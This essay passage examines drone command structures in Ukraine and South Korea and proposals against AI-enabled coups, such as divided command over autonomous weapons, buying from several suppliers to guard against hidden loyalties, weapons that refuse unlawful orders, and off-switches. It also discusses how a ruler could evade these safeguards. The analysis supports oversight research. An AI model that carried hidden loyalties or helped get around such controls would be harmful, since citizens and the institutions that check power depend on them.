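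Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces look more like an extra service than a monopoly, because ordinary brigades, the National Guard and the intelligence services fly their own drones. They still have a lot of firepower for their size. Their commander, Robert Brovdi, said in 2025 that they had about 2 per cent of the military's personnel and accounted for about a third of the targets it hit. Drone crews are spread across these organisations, but all units must use the same live map, and whoever runs it has a kind of power that no single drone commander has.

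Rivalry between services also weakens them in war. Rulers who fear coups discourage their forces from talking to each other, and Luttwak blames this for several Arab defeats. Ukraine's drones are effective largely because one unit can strike what another has seen, so a government at war can't keep its units apart for long without losing much of that effectiveness.

South Korea is the clearest recent example of a drone command in political trouble. It created its Drone Operations Command in September 2023 to manage drones across the army, navy and air force, according to Daum's *Drone command should disband*. In October 2024 South Korean drones flew over Pyongyang. On 3 December President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, but lawmakers got into parliament and voted it down, so he withdrew it after six hours.

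In June 2026 a court found that Yoon had ordered the flights to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. His former defence minister received 30 years in prison, and the drone command's former chief received a suspended three-year sentence (The Korea Times, 2026). Yoon also received 30 years and appealed within hours. His lawyers said he had neither ordered nor approved the flights, which they called a legitimate response to the North's rubbish-carrying balloons (The Week, 2026).

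If the court was right, the command helped a president who wanted more power without attacking anybody at home. A small organisation that can send drones across a border is useful for creating an emergency, because few people need to know and no pilot can be captured. Drones were much less useful on the night of 3 December. Yoon needed people to keep lawmakers out of the chamber or drag them from it, and the soldiers he sent did neither.

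A defence ministry study later recommended disbanding the command. The government has since chosen to reorganise it into a drone headquarters (Jeon 2026, *S. Korea's Defense Ministry launches drone overhaul*) and to spread drones across ordinary units instead of relying on a central command (Asharq Al-Awsat, *SKorea Says to Train 500,000 'Drone Warriors' to Counter NKorea*). It acted partly for military reasons, since critics had complained about overlapping roles and airspace disputes, but the change still makes it harder for one officer to control most of the country's drones.

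### Safeguards against a ruler already in office

*AI-enabled coups* proposes dividing command over autonomous weapons so that no one person controls enough of them for a coup. Officers could each command a small group of machines, or a large group could need several officials' approval to act, perhaps with a court able to block the order. This would seriously hinder a general or a company executive, who can't choose the other officials.

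A ruler in office can often replace officials who refuse an order. If five officials must approve it and each candidate for the job has a 60 per cent chance of agreeing, the ruler would have to try about eight people, on average, to fill the five posts. But dismissals take time and attract attention. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general resigned, his deputy also refused, and the third official in line carried out the order that evening. The public outcry helped to end Nixon's presidency ten months later. Divided command is therefore a good way to expose a ruler who still has to face a parliament, a press and elections. It would be a stronger check if parliament or the courts chose some of the officials.

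Buying from several suppliers works best against hidden loyalties. If each of two companies had a 5 per cent chance of supplying compromised machines, and the chances were unrelated, the chance that both did so would be 1 in 400. Davidson also suggests having one company's AI operate a robot while another's can shut it down. The protection disappears if both companies build their products with the same underlying AI. It is also weak against a ruler who gives his orders openly, since he can stop buying from a company that objects and, in an autocracy, may own both.

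The most ambitious proposal is to build systems that refuse unlawful orders. This would restore the check that human soldiers provide, and perhaps improve on it, since a machine doesn't fear prison or worry about which side will win. But it is hard to decide what the law is during a crisis, when a president and a parliament may both claim to be acting legally. Filan points out that the US Constitution provides for an army and a navy but doesn't mention an air force. A committee that interpreted the law for the machines could use them to take power.

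Machines that refuse too rigidly could also do harm. Filan noted that the United States exists because some British subjects broke the law, and Davidson agreed that machines that always enforced existing law might prevent changes people would later welcome.

Davidson and his co-authors suggest a simpler rule that might be easier to check. It would forbid autonomous weapons to fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave rebellions to human soldiers. But Ukraine is fighting on its own territory, so its weapons would have to distinguish invaders from citizens, and some citizens fight for the invader. A ruler could also get around the rule by calling protesters foreign fighters.

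A ruler in office could also replace the software. Engineers would have to write and install the new version, and one of them might tell the public, but this protection would shrink as AI took over more of the programming. Davidson and his co-authors accept that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. They think the safeguards would still prevent some coups, because some leaders would seize power only if it were easy, and because other powerful people would resist attempts to remove the safeguards.

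That reasoning applies to countries where others can still resist. In Russia or Belarus the ruler would have to impose the safeguards on himself. Outsiders could refuse to sell him the most capable AI, but Davidson expects this only to delay his getting it, since China will eventually have its own and sell it to autocracies that want it. Another proposal is a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. If the ruler holds it, he can disable a mutineer's drones and keep his own. A foreign supplier could hold it instead, much as SpaceX controls access to Starlink, but a ruler who knew about the switch would probably buy his drones elsewhere.
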